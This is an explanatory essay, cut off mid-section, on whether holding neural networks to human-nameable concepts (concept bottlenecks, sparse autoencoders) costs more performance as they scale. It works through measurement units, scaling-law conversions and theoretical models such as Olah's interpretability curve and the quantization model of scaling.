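# Whether holding AI systems to human concepts costs more as they become more capable

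## What it means to hold an AI system to human concepts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. As it learns, a network forms its own internal distinctions, which are numbers that rise for some inputs and fall for others. Some of these match concepts people already have, and others may match nothing anyone has a word for. A human-concept constraint requires a system to represent things, or reason, in concepts people can name and recognise. People can inspect and correct such a system more easily, but it may perform worse than a system free to use any distinction that helps. This loss of performance is called the capability cost of the constraint.

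It is an open question whether holding AI systems to human concepts sacrifices more performance as they become more capable. Many developers assume that making a system readable reduces its performance. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 report from a company that sells models trained under such a constraint, disputes that assumption. If the loss grows with capability, the developers of the strongest systems give up the most by keeping them readable, and readable systems become harder to keep in use. A loss that stays level or shrinks would not add to that difficulty.

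### From a photograph to a species name

A neural network can name the species of a bird in a photograph. The photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and passes through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron is a small calculation that multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning any negative total into zero. This gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The activations of a whole layer are the network's internal representation of the photograph at that stage. The last layer gives each species a score, and the species with the highest score is the answer. Language models do the same kind of arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text, but "neuron" usually has a narrower meaning there. *Neurons as an Interpretable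 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the units in the middle of one type of layer.

During training, the program starts with random weights, compares its answers with the correct species for thousands of photographs, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This procedure doesn't require any neuron to track red wings or hooked beaks, but one may come to do so because it is useful. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which every neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. They had seen some neurons of this kind in real networks, but few in large language models.

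They also allow for features that nobody has named. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might come to rely on a chemical structure that people would not at first understand. A constraint that excluded that structure would also remove whatever accuracy it adds, which is the basic reason to expect such constraints to reduce capability.

### Predicting the concepts first

The simplest way to impose the constraint is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which the prediction has to pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to make one out of an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, then added a second penalty during training that pulled each neuron toward its assigned concept. In the bird program, one neuron stands for "red wing" and another for "hooked beak", and the rest of the network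 receives only these neurons' values. The first part of the network, *g*, turns the photograph *x* into concept values *c* = *g*(*x*), and the second part, *f*, turns those into a species, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, call the two parts the concept extractor and the inference layer. The inference layer is typically a weighted sum.

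An example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose the extractor gives a photograph 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". If the red-winged blackbird has a weight of 3 on the wing and −2 on the beak, it scores 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5. A hawk with weights of −1 and 4 scores −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5. The program answers "blackbird", and anyone can see why. If a birdwatcher then notices that the beak is hooked and changes the 0.1 to 1, the blackbird drops to 0.7, the hawk rises to 3.1, and the program answers "hawk". Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this on knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting just two concepts per image cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

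The constraint covers only part of the network. As Debole and colleagues point out, the extractor is itself an opaque network. A person can see that the program scored the wing as red, and how that counted toward the answer, but not how the program arrived at "red". The constraint also depends on a concept vocabulary, the set of concepts the system may use. For the birds, this was a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes; *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives "has_wing_color_red" as an example. A vocabulary is fixed if it never changes, and extensible if people can learn new concepts and add them. Adding a concept to a standard bottleneck means labelling the training photographs again.

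The concept constraint made Koh and colleagues' network less accurate at identifying species in a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Their unconstrained baseline, the same kind of network trained on the same photographs without the concept penalty, named the wrong species 17.5% of the time. When they trained the extractor on the concepts alone, the error rose to about 24%, whether the inference layer then learned from the true concept values or from the extractor's predictions. When they trained both parts together, it was 19.9%. The constraint therefore raised the error by 2.4 to almost 7 percentage points. The increase was smallest in the joint training, which enforced the concepts most loosely, counting an error on any one concept a hundredth as much as an error on the species.

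Even the low figure needs to be read with care, because some of a bottleneck's accuracy can come from leakage, which is information that a concept's number carries beyond what the concept means. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the human annotations of the same bird photographs alone, and these classifiers identified the species correctly only about 37% of the time.

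Holding the model to human concepts did not increase its error on the knee x-rays. The joint bottleneck had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the baseline. This is probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces, to assign the grade, so the concepts already contain most of the information needed to predict it.

### Inside a network without the constraint

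In an unconstrained network, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference. If the activations are *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, where each *f* is the strength of a feature and each *w* its direction, then a reading along *w*₁ picks up *f*₁ plus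 a share of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. In a regular pentagon, that share is about 0.31 for each neighbour. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them is rare too, and the rule that turns negative totals into zero filters out some of what remains. "Red wing" and "hooked beak" could share neurons with little interference if few photographs showed both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition, that each feature can still be read back to within a stated tolerance despite the overlap.

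If features lie along overlapping directions, inspecting neurons one by one will not find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find them by rewriting the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on activations recorded from trained language models. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of coefficients, *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary entry by its coefficient and adds the results to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary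 has more entries than the activation vector has numbers, often far more, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Each entry is called a latent. To find out what a latent stands for, people (or another language model) look at the inputs that activate it and write a description. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that responded only to apostrophes. In a bird classifier, one might hope for a latent that responds only to red wings.

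Superposition is now disputed as the explanation for mixed neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that poor tools and fixable design flaws made early networks look more tangled than they were. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If this is right, unconstrained networks may already work in units that people can describe, and a constraint might take less away from them. But people wrote these descriptions after studying the neurons, and a neuron with a concise description would not necessarily fit a list drawn up beforehand, like the 112 bird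 attributes.

### Training under the constraint and describing a finished model

A concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder can affect performance differently, even though both can let us say something like "this number stands for red wings".

Training under the constraint changes the network. The bird bottleneck model has different weights from its baseline and makes different mistakes, and more of them, so it is less useful.

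Describing a finished network does not change it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that seeks to describe a network's transformations "in human-understandable language" (Anthropic, 2025). Fitting a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary bird classifier and labeling every latent alters none of the classifier's weights, so it still gets 17.5% of the birds wrong. The description, however, may be incomplete or false. When Koh and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the 112 attributes from their finished baseline, they got about 9% of the attribute values wrong, compared with about 3% in the bottleneck. Guide Labs also objects that such a reading shows that the information is present in the network but does not show whether the network uses it. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but Shi and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders.

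A description can make a model less accurate once it replaces the original computation. Suppose an engineer feeds the reconstruction *x̂* to the later layers in place of *x*. The model can then no longer use anything the dictionary missed, and Cunningham and colleagues found that sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies the same idea in a bottleneck model. It fits a sparse autoencoder to a finished vision model, names the latents, and trains a new final layer that takes only the latents as input. One version used five concepts for each class to separate land birds from water birds and reached 82.8% accuracy. Simplifying a network without a dictionary can also reduce its accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model to zero, its prediction error rose by 2.9%.

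This difference affects what counts as evidence of lost capability. If researchers find that larger models are harder to describe, they have learned something about descriptions, but the models still perform their tasks as well as before. People would lose capability only if they insisted on using the described version or refused to use models that nobody could describe.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

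The cost of holding a system to human concepts, at a given level of capability, is the performance of the unconstrained baseline minus the performance of the constrained system. The question is how this difference changes as capability increases. The bird results give the difference for only one size of network, so they can't show a trend.

"More capable" can mean that a system has more parameters (the adjustable weights) or that its developers spent more computing power on training it. Guide Labs uses this meaning and compares models with and without a concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute. This meaning is the easiest to test because an experimenter can choose the size and train a matched pair of models.

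"More capable" can also mean scoring higher on a task. Scores usually rise with size, but they have a ceiling. Once both bird classifiers name nearly every photograph correctly, the gap between them in percentage points must be small, regardless of how they work internally.

"More capable" can also mean better than any human. When a program is no better than a good birdwatcher, at least one person can draw the distinctions the task needs, even if that person struggles to put them into words. But if a network separates two populations of birds that no ornithologist can tell apart, it may be relying on something no one has a word for. A model can use a thousand times more compute than its predecessor and still be well short of this point, so we can't infer from a result about size what happens beyond human skill.

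Under each meaning, the cost could grow, stay level or shrink as systems become more capable. It would grow if stronger bird classifiers drew a larger share of their accuracy from distinctions outside the 112 attributes. It would stay level if the constraint took away the same amount at every size, which Guide Labs calls a fixed offset as opposed to a growing penalty. It would shrink if stronger networks mainly became better at recognising the attributes, and so made fewer mistakes in getting from the photograph to "red wing". The answer also depends on the unit, since the cost for the same pair of systems can be level when measured in accuracy and rising when measured in computing power. A cost that grows under a fixed vocabulary might not grow under an extensible one, if ornithologists could learn from the network what separates the two populations and name it.

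## How the cost is measured, and why the unit changes the answer

Researchers can state a capability cost in at least seven ways and can convert some of these into others. For example, a constraint that adds the same prediction error to every model in a series wastes a growing share of the computing power used to train them.

### Accuracy gaps and loss gaps

The accuracy gap is the difference in the percentage of correct answers, such as the 2.4 to almost 7 points for Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between tests or across a series of models. If the baseline gets 17.5% of the birds wrong, an extra 2.4 points of error means about 14% more mistakes. If the baseline gets 1% wrong, the same 2.4 points more than triples the number of mistakes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive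 retraining*, point out that 5% on one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) may reflect a bigger gain in capability than 5% on another.

Language models allow a finer measure. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

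The loss gap is the constrained model's loss minus the baseline's. With a gap of 0.1 nats, the constrained model typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower. Because the loss is an average over tokens, the gap doesn't show which predictions got worse. The same 0.1 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from an extra 10 nats on one token in a hundred, and those tokens might be the technical terms that matter most to a user.

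A loss gap also means little unless researchers test both models on the same text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explains that easier text gives a lower loss regardless of its quality as training data. The method of calculation matters too, because some of the models Guide Labs trained are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, and researchers can only estimate their loss. Four estimators gave results up to a nat apart for the same models.

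### From a loss gap to computing power

It is hard to tell whether 0.1 nats is a lot. The compute-equivalent cost is easier to interpret. It is how many times more training compute the constrained model used than an unconstrained model would need to perform equally well. This is the inverse of the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues used to compare ways of improving finished models. They took a model trained with compute *C*, measured its score after the improvement, and estimated the compute *C*′ an unimproved model would need to reach that score. The gain is *C*′/*C*. A constraint usually makes a model worse, so *C*′ is smaller than *C*, and the cost is *C*/*C*′.

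Finding *C*′ requires a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of models of several sizes. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A*·*C*^(−*a*).

*L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, *E* = *A*·*C*^(−*a*), is the excess loss, which shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a constrained model trained with compute *C* has a loss gap of *d*, so its loss is *L*∞ + *E* + *d*. An unconstrained model with compute *C*′ matches it when *A*·*C*′^(−*a*) = *E* + *d*. Dividing both sides by *E* gives (*C*/*C*′)^*a* = (*E* + *d*)/*E*, and therefore

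*C*/*C*′ = ((*E* + *d*)/*E*)^(1/*a*).

The cost depends on how large the gap *d* is relative to *E*. *E* shrinks as the baseline improves, so the same gap becomes relatively larger, and raising the result to the power 1/*a* magnifies it.

The table uses a realistic value for *a* from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022. Their formula has an exponent *α* for model size and an exponent *β* for the amount of training text. If developers divide their compute between the two in the best way, *a* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*), or about 0.15.

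| Excess loss *E* (nats) | Baseline compute, relative to the first row | Compute-equivalent cost if the loss gap stays at 0.1 | Loss gap if the compute-equivalent cost stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 3.4 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | about 46,000 | 15 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | about 4.6 million | about 100 | 0.011 |

As compute increases, a constant loss gap therefore corresponds to a growing compute-equivalent cost, and the gap must shrink for that cost to stay constant. This growth is gradual. Starting from an excess loss of 1, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the cost of a 0.1-nat gap from 1.9-fold to 5.2-fold. But a model with a permanent gap of 0.1 could never get below *L*∞ + 0.1, a loss the baseline would pass with a finite amount of compute.

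The multiplier can change a lot with scale, as measurements of other changes to language models show, so a single figure means little without the scale at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between model size and text was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for models the size of PaLM, which is much larger.

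The conversion is also sensitive to *L*∞, which nobody can observe directly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published graph and found a formula that fits them better than the original. The new formula raises *L*∞ from 1.69 to 1.82 and *a* from about 0.15 to 0.18. For a baseline loss of 2.0 and a loss gap of 0.1, the cost is about 6-fold under the original formula and almost 12-fold under the new one.

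Researchers who have trained smaller baselines can find *C*′ among those models. Forecasting the cost for larger models means extending the curve, which is much less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found formulas that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's answer. When extended to 300 times the largest training compute, these formulas gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by 14-fold to 146-fold. Differences that large could easily hide a real change in the cost of a constraint.

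### One test on GPT-4, measured two ways

In a test at OpenAI, the choice of unit made a large cost look tiny. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They then replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured GPT-4's loss.

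The usual way to report such a result was the share of loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after researchers replace all the activations at that point with zeros. A reconstruction that did no better than zeros would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%, but GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

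Both numbers describe the same rise in loss. The first looks good because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction undoes most of the damage. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats (an invented figure), the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, nearly twice the gap in the worked example above. If *a* was about 0.15 for GPT-4, the conversion formula implies that a tenfold drop in equivalent training compute makes (*E* + *d*)/*E* equal to 10^0.15, or 1.41, so the reconstruction added 41% to GPT-4's excess loss.

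*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the zeros with average activations, because zeros put the network into states outside its normal range and exaggerate the damage. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score is still a percentage of the damage done by another intervention.

The percentage of variance explained can be misleading in a similar way. It is the share of the variation in a network's activations that a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in one open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, almost all the variation lay along a single direction. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

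The tenfold figure measures the loss from running GPT-4 through that dictionary, not from holding it to human concepts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be able to interpret the dictionary's entries. Keeping only the entries that people understood could have increased the loss.

### Parameters, exponents and completeness

Developers sometimes measure the cost in extra parameters. In Guide Labs' models, the layer that holds the concepts accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, and about 4% in the company's 8-billion-parameter model. The share falls because the concept layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows with the width squared times the number of layers. The layer therefore takes relatively less memory and compute in larger models, but its share of parameters doesn't measure how much worse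 the predictions are. The decline also depends on keeping the vocabulary at 33,732 named concepts for every size. If larger models needed larger vocabularies, the share would fall more slowly, or might not fall at all.

A change in the scaling exponent is a more direct sign of a growing cost, since the exponent gives the rate at which loss falls with compute. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) compares two models whose losses are *αC*^(−*β*₁) and *αC*^(−*β*₂). If *β*₁ is twice *β*₂, the compute the second model needs to match the first model's loss grows as the square of the first model's compute. The extra compute needed to offset a constraint that lowered the exponent would therefore grow with scale.

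Exponents depend heavily on the formula used to fit them. With a plain power law and no irreducible loss, Guide Labs found an exponent of −0.060 for its ordinary next-token models and −0.070 for the concept-constrained versions. The company's fixed offset is this difference in exponents, not a constant gap in loss. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute improves the constrained model's loss relative to the baseline's by about 2.3%, or 0.07 nats at a loss of 3. If this trend continued, the constrained models would eventually overtake the baseline. Guide Labs offers a more plausible explanation, that the large concept layer handicaps the smallest models and so makes the curve look steeper than it is.

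Adding an irreducible loss, *L*∞, to the formula cut the error in predicting the 8-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.47 nats to 0.11. But for the next-token models, the new formula put *L*∞ at 1.857 without concepts and 1.193 with them, on the same text. If *L*∞ measures how unpredictable the text is, the concept layer should not change it. An error of 0.66 nats in *L*∞ would make any conversion of a 0.1-nat gap into compute unreliable.

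Concept completeness measures how much of a finished model's accuracy a set of concepts can account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

(best accuracy using only the concept scores − chance) / (the model's accuracy − chance).

Completeness is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains when it predicts from the concept scores alone. It is measured by training a small network to turn the scores back into activations, which then pass through the model's remaining layers. Suppose a bird classifier is right 82.5% of the time, chance is 0.5%, and the concept scores alone give 62%. The completeness is (62 − 0.5)/(82.5 − 0.5), or 0.75.

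Completeness is a ratio, so it can stay level while the accuracy gap grows. At a completeness of 0.75, a model that is 50 points better than chance loses 12.5 points, and one that is 90 points better loses 22.5. A single missing concept can also reduce the score from 1 to 0. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model's answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, and each feature is as likely to be present as absent. If one feature is unknown, the best anyone can do is guess. A high score also doesn't show that people understand the concepts, since the calculation never involves a person.

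### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should train the constrained model and its baseline on the same data, test them on the same text with the same estimator, and match their total compute, including whatever the constraint itself uses. Guide Labs counts the arithmetic in the concept layer but not the compute it used to label the training text. It trained the baselines with up to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the small concept models with up to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the largest of these budgets has no matching baseline. It estimated the best model size at each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in that method.

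Researchers also need to compare several sizes, because the ranking of two models can reverse with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), openCLIP did better than openMaMMUT at small scales and worse at large ones, with the switch coming between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on every dataset and task compared. The trend may not be visible at all in very small models. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, found that the loss curve had not settled into its long-run slope at compute budgets of up to about 10¹⁷ operations.

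Finally, a comparison needs a count of side channels, which are routes that carry information to the output without passing through the named concepts. If most of the information bypasses the constraint, the constraint will appear to have little downside at any model size.

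## Theoretical arguments for and against a growing cost

Chris Olah conjectured early on that neural networks become harder to understand as they improve, then easier, then harder again. At the time, he led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long discussions with Olah, who called the write-up a "pretty accurate description of my present views".

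### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how the interpretability of models changes as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients show what matters. Somewhat larger models are hard to interpret. Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Even larger models can express the proper concepts and become easier to interpret again. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, which is older and less accurate. Olah expected this improvement to stop at around human-level performance, as models moved on to concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

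This conjecture is about how easy networks are to read, but it also has implications for the capability cost. A network too small to form a proper concept of a hooked beak would lose accuracy if its designers forced it to use one. A larger network that forms the concept anyway would lose little. A network that relies on concepts no human has would lose whatever those concepts contribute. The cost would therefore fall as networks approach human level and rise beyond it, so a downward trend among today's weaker models could be a poor guide to later, more capable ones.

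Olah's own comments suggest that people may still be able to understand systems on the final decline, with enough effort. Beneath Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, would sit on the curve. Olah could only speculate without studying the program, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. Even ordinary vision models have some, and Olah had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. Olah hoped people could also understand the Go program's abstractions with effort, and expected the downward slope to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who has absorbed them, but "take more and more effort to understand". That effort takes time, but the system loses capability only if people stop learning and hold it to the concepts they already have.

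Hubinger thought the final drop in readability might disappear if people had AI systems to help them read the network. Readability could then level off or even keep rising. That might be enough to catch dangerous behaviour, but a concept that people can't understand without a machine's help still wouldn't meet a human-concept constraint.

There was little evidence for the curve. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan objected that better image classifiers only appear to use near-human concepts, since nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to interpret. Humans easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover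 those concepts from the brain's wiring.

### What a fixed vocabulary would cost

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a simple theory of how networks improve, which can be used to put numbers on the last part of Olah's curve. It proposes that networks learn a long list of separate skills, called quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a numerical sequence. A network either has a skill or doesn't. A well-trained network learns the skills that are useful most often first, and a larger network gets further down the list. The frequencies follow a power law, in which the *k*th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)), where *α* is a positive constant.

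Suppose that each skill cuts the loss from *b* to *a* on the tokens where it applies. The excess loss of a network with the first *n* skills comes from all the skills it has not learned, and adding these up gives approximately

*E*(*n*) = *c*·*n*^(−*α*), with *c* = (*b* − *a*)/(*α*·*ζ*(*α* + 1)).

Here *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2^(*α*+1) + 1/3^(*α*+1) + …, which makes the shares add up to one. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with 100 times as many parameters learns 100 times as many skills, and its loss falls as a power law in its size, as researchers observe.

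Michaud and colleagues do not consider a human-concept constraint, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that people have names for only the first *K* skills, and that the constraint limits a network to those. As long as *n* is no larger than *K*, the constraint takes nothing away. Beyond that point the constrained network stays at an excess loss of *c*·*K*^(−*α*) while the baseline continues to improve. The loss gap is

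*c*(*K*^(−*α*) − *n*^(−*α*)).

With *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 10,000, the gap is 0.01*c* − 0.001*c* = 0.009*c* for a baseline with a million skills, and 0.01*c* − 0.0001*c* = 0.0099*c* for a baseline with 100 million. The gap never reaches 0.01*c*, however large the baseline becomes. If a skill saves 2 nats each time it applies, *c* is about 1.5 nats, so the gap stays below about 0.015 nats.

The same results look very different when measured by network size. In both cases the constrained network performs like an unconstrained one with 10,000 skills, which is 100 times smaller than the baseline with a million skills and 10,000 times smaller than the one with 100 million. This ratio has no upper limit. The difference in training compute is even larger, because rare skills take more text to learn. In the theory, the text a network needs grows as *n*^(*α*+1), so with *α* = 0.5 it takes 1,000 times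 as much text to learn 100 times as many skills. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller baseline takes about 100,000 times as much compute to train as the 10,000-skill network, and the larger one about 10 billion times as much.

These figures assume that the vocabulary stays fixed. The table shows what happens if it grows instead, by the time the baseline has reached 100 million skills. In every row, people can name 10,000 skills when the baseline has a million, so the gap starts at 0.009*c* and the equivalent network starts out 100 times smaller.

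| How the vocabulary grows | Skills people can name by then | Loss gap | How many times smaller an equally good unconstrained network is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10,000 | 0.0099*c* | 10,000 |
| With the square root of *n* | 100,000 | 0.0031*c* | 1,000 |
| In proportion to *n* | 1 million | 0.0009*c* | 100 |

If people can always name 1% of the baseline's skills, the loss gap shrinks in proportion to the excess loss and the cost in size stays constant. If their vocabulary grows too slowly to maintain that share, the loss gap can shrink to a third of what it was while the cost in size grows tenfold. Anyone who looked only at the loss would wrongly conclude that the cost of the constraint was falling.

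The values of *K* and *α* are illustrative, and an *α* of 0.5 is much too high for language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a series of open language models, and found an exponent of about 0.083 after leaving out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. With an exponent that low, rare skills account for much more of the loss, and the gap approaches its ceiling slowly. It would reach 32% of the ceiling when the baseline has a million skills and 53% when it has 100 million, compared with 90% and 99% in the worked example. So for language, the loss gap from a fixed vocabulary should visibly grow. The cost in size would still be 100 and then 10,000, because it depends only on *n*/*K*.

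The assumption that the skills people can name are exactly the most useful ones is also a simplification. People probably have words for most of what comes up often, but a network may often use some skills that nobody has needed to describe. The cost would then appear in smaller models and be larger, since each missing skill would affect many predictions.

Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. They could produce the predicted behaviour in a toy task with 500 subtasks, each requiring the network to tell whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. On real language, the Pythia models improved on most tokens at several model sizes rather than just one. This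 could mean that most predictions draw on many skills, or that there are no separate skills and improvement is gradual. The theory also treats skills as independent. If advanced skills build on earlier ones, one skill that nobody can name might block many that people could name.

As a more direct test, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This weakly supports the claim that skill frequencies follow a power law. The falling loss doesn't settle the matter either, because *The semantic landscape paradigm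 for neural networks* (2023) derives power-law scaling from an exponential distribution of barriers to learning, without assuming that skills have power-law frequencies.

### Combining the concepts people already have

The derivation gives every skill its own name, but people can describe something new by combining words they already know. If 16 of the 33,732 named concepts in Guide Labs' models are active at a time, there are about 10^59 possible combinations. Most would be meaningless, but even a tiny fraction of them could describe 100 million skills without anyone learning a new word.

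Whether a network can make use of these combinations depends on the layer that reads them. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the one in Guide Labs' models. The score of an output token *y* is

score(*y*) = Σ *wᵢ*·(*vᵢ*·*u_y*),

where *wᵢ* is the activation of concept *i*, *vᵢ* is the concept's learned vector and *u_y* is the token's. The number in brackets is fixed once training ends. As in the bird program, each concept adds its own separate amount to the score, so no concept can alter the effect of another.

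A sum like this cannot make some distinctions. Suppose every member of a bird species has either a red wing or a hooked beak but never both, and a program has to tell the species apart from a rival whose members have both features or neither. Let *s* be the first species' score minus the rival's. It starts at *s*₀, and a red wing adds *w*₁ and a hooked beak adds *w*₂. The program gets the single-feature birds right only if *s*₀ + *w*₁ and *s*₀ + *w*₂ are both positive, and it gets the rivals with neither feature right only if *s*₀ is negative. Adding the first two conditions gives 2*s*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0, so *s*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than −*s*₀, which is positive. Any weights that get all those birds right will therefore misidentify every rival that has both features.

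Addition works when clues favor the same word. A language model exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so adding to a score multiplies the odds. A word that is common in both medical text and apologies becomes even more likely in a doctor's apology. Combinations that mean something different from the sum of their parts are harder to handle this way.

A more flexible read-out could handle those, but people would find it harder to follow. Sixteen on-or-off concepts can form 65,536 patterns, and nobody could take in a table with a separate answer for each, even if every word in it were familiar. The network's earlier layers could compute the combination instead, but they would have to pass on the result as a named concept. If the vocabulary has no suitable concept, the network can only encode the result in the values of other concepts, which is called leakage.

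So combining concepts can reduce the capability cost, but it makes the explanation longer. Olah accepted this trade-off for whole networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes translating a network into code people can understand, and acknowledges that the code might be as big as the Linux kernel, the huge program at the core of many operating systems. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, proposed testing whether such a translation could replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. A translation that passed would have no capability cost, even if it took a long time to read.

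### Many equally accurate models

The fixed-vocabulary argument also assumes that nothing can replace the skills people can't name. But a network might reach nearly the same accuracy using skills that people do understand.

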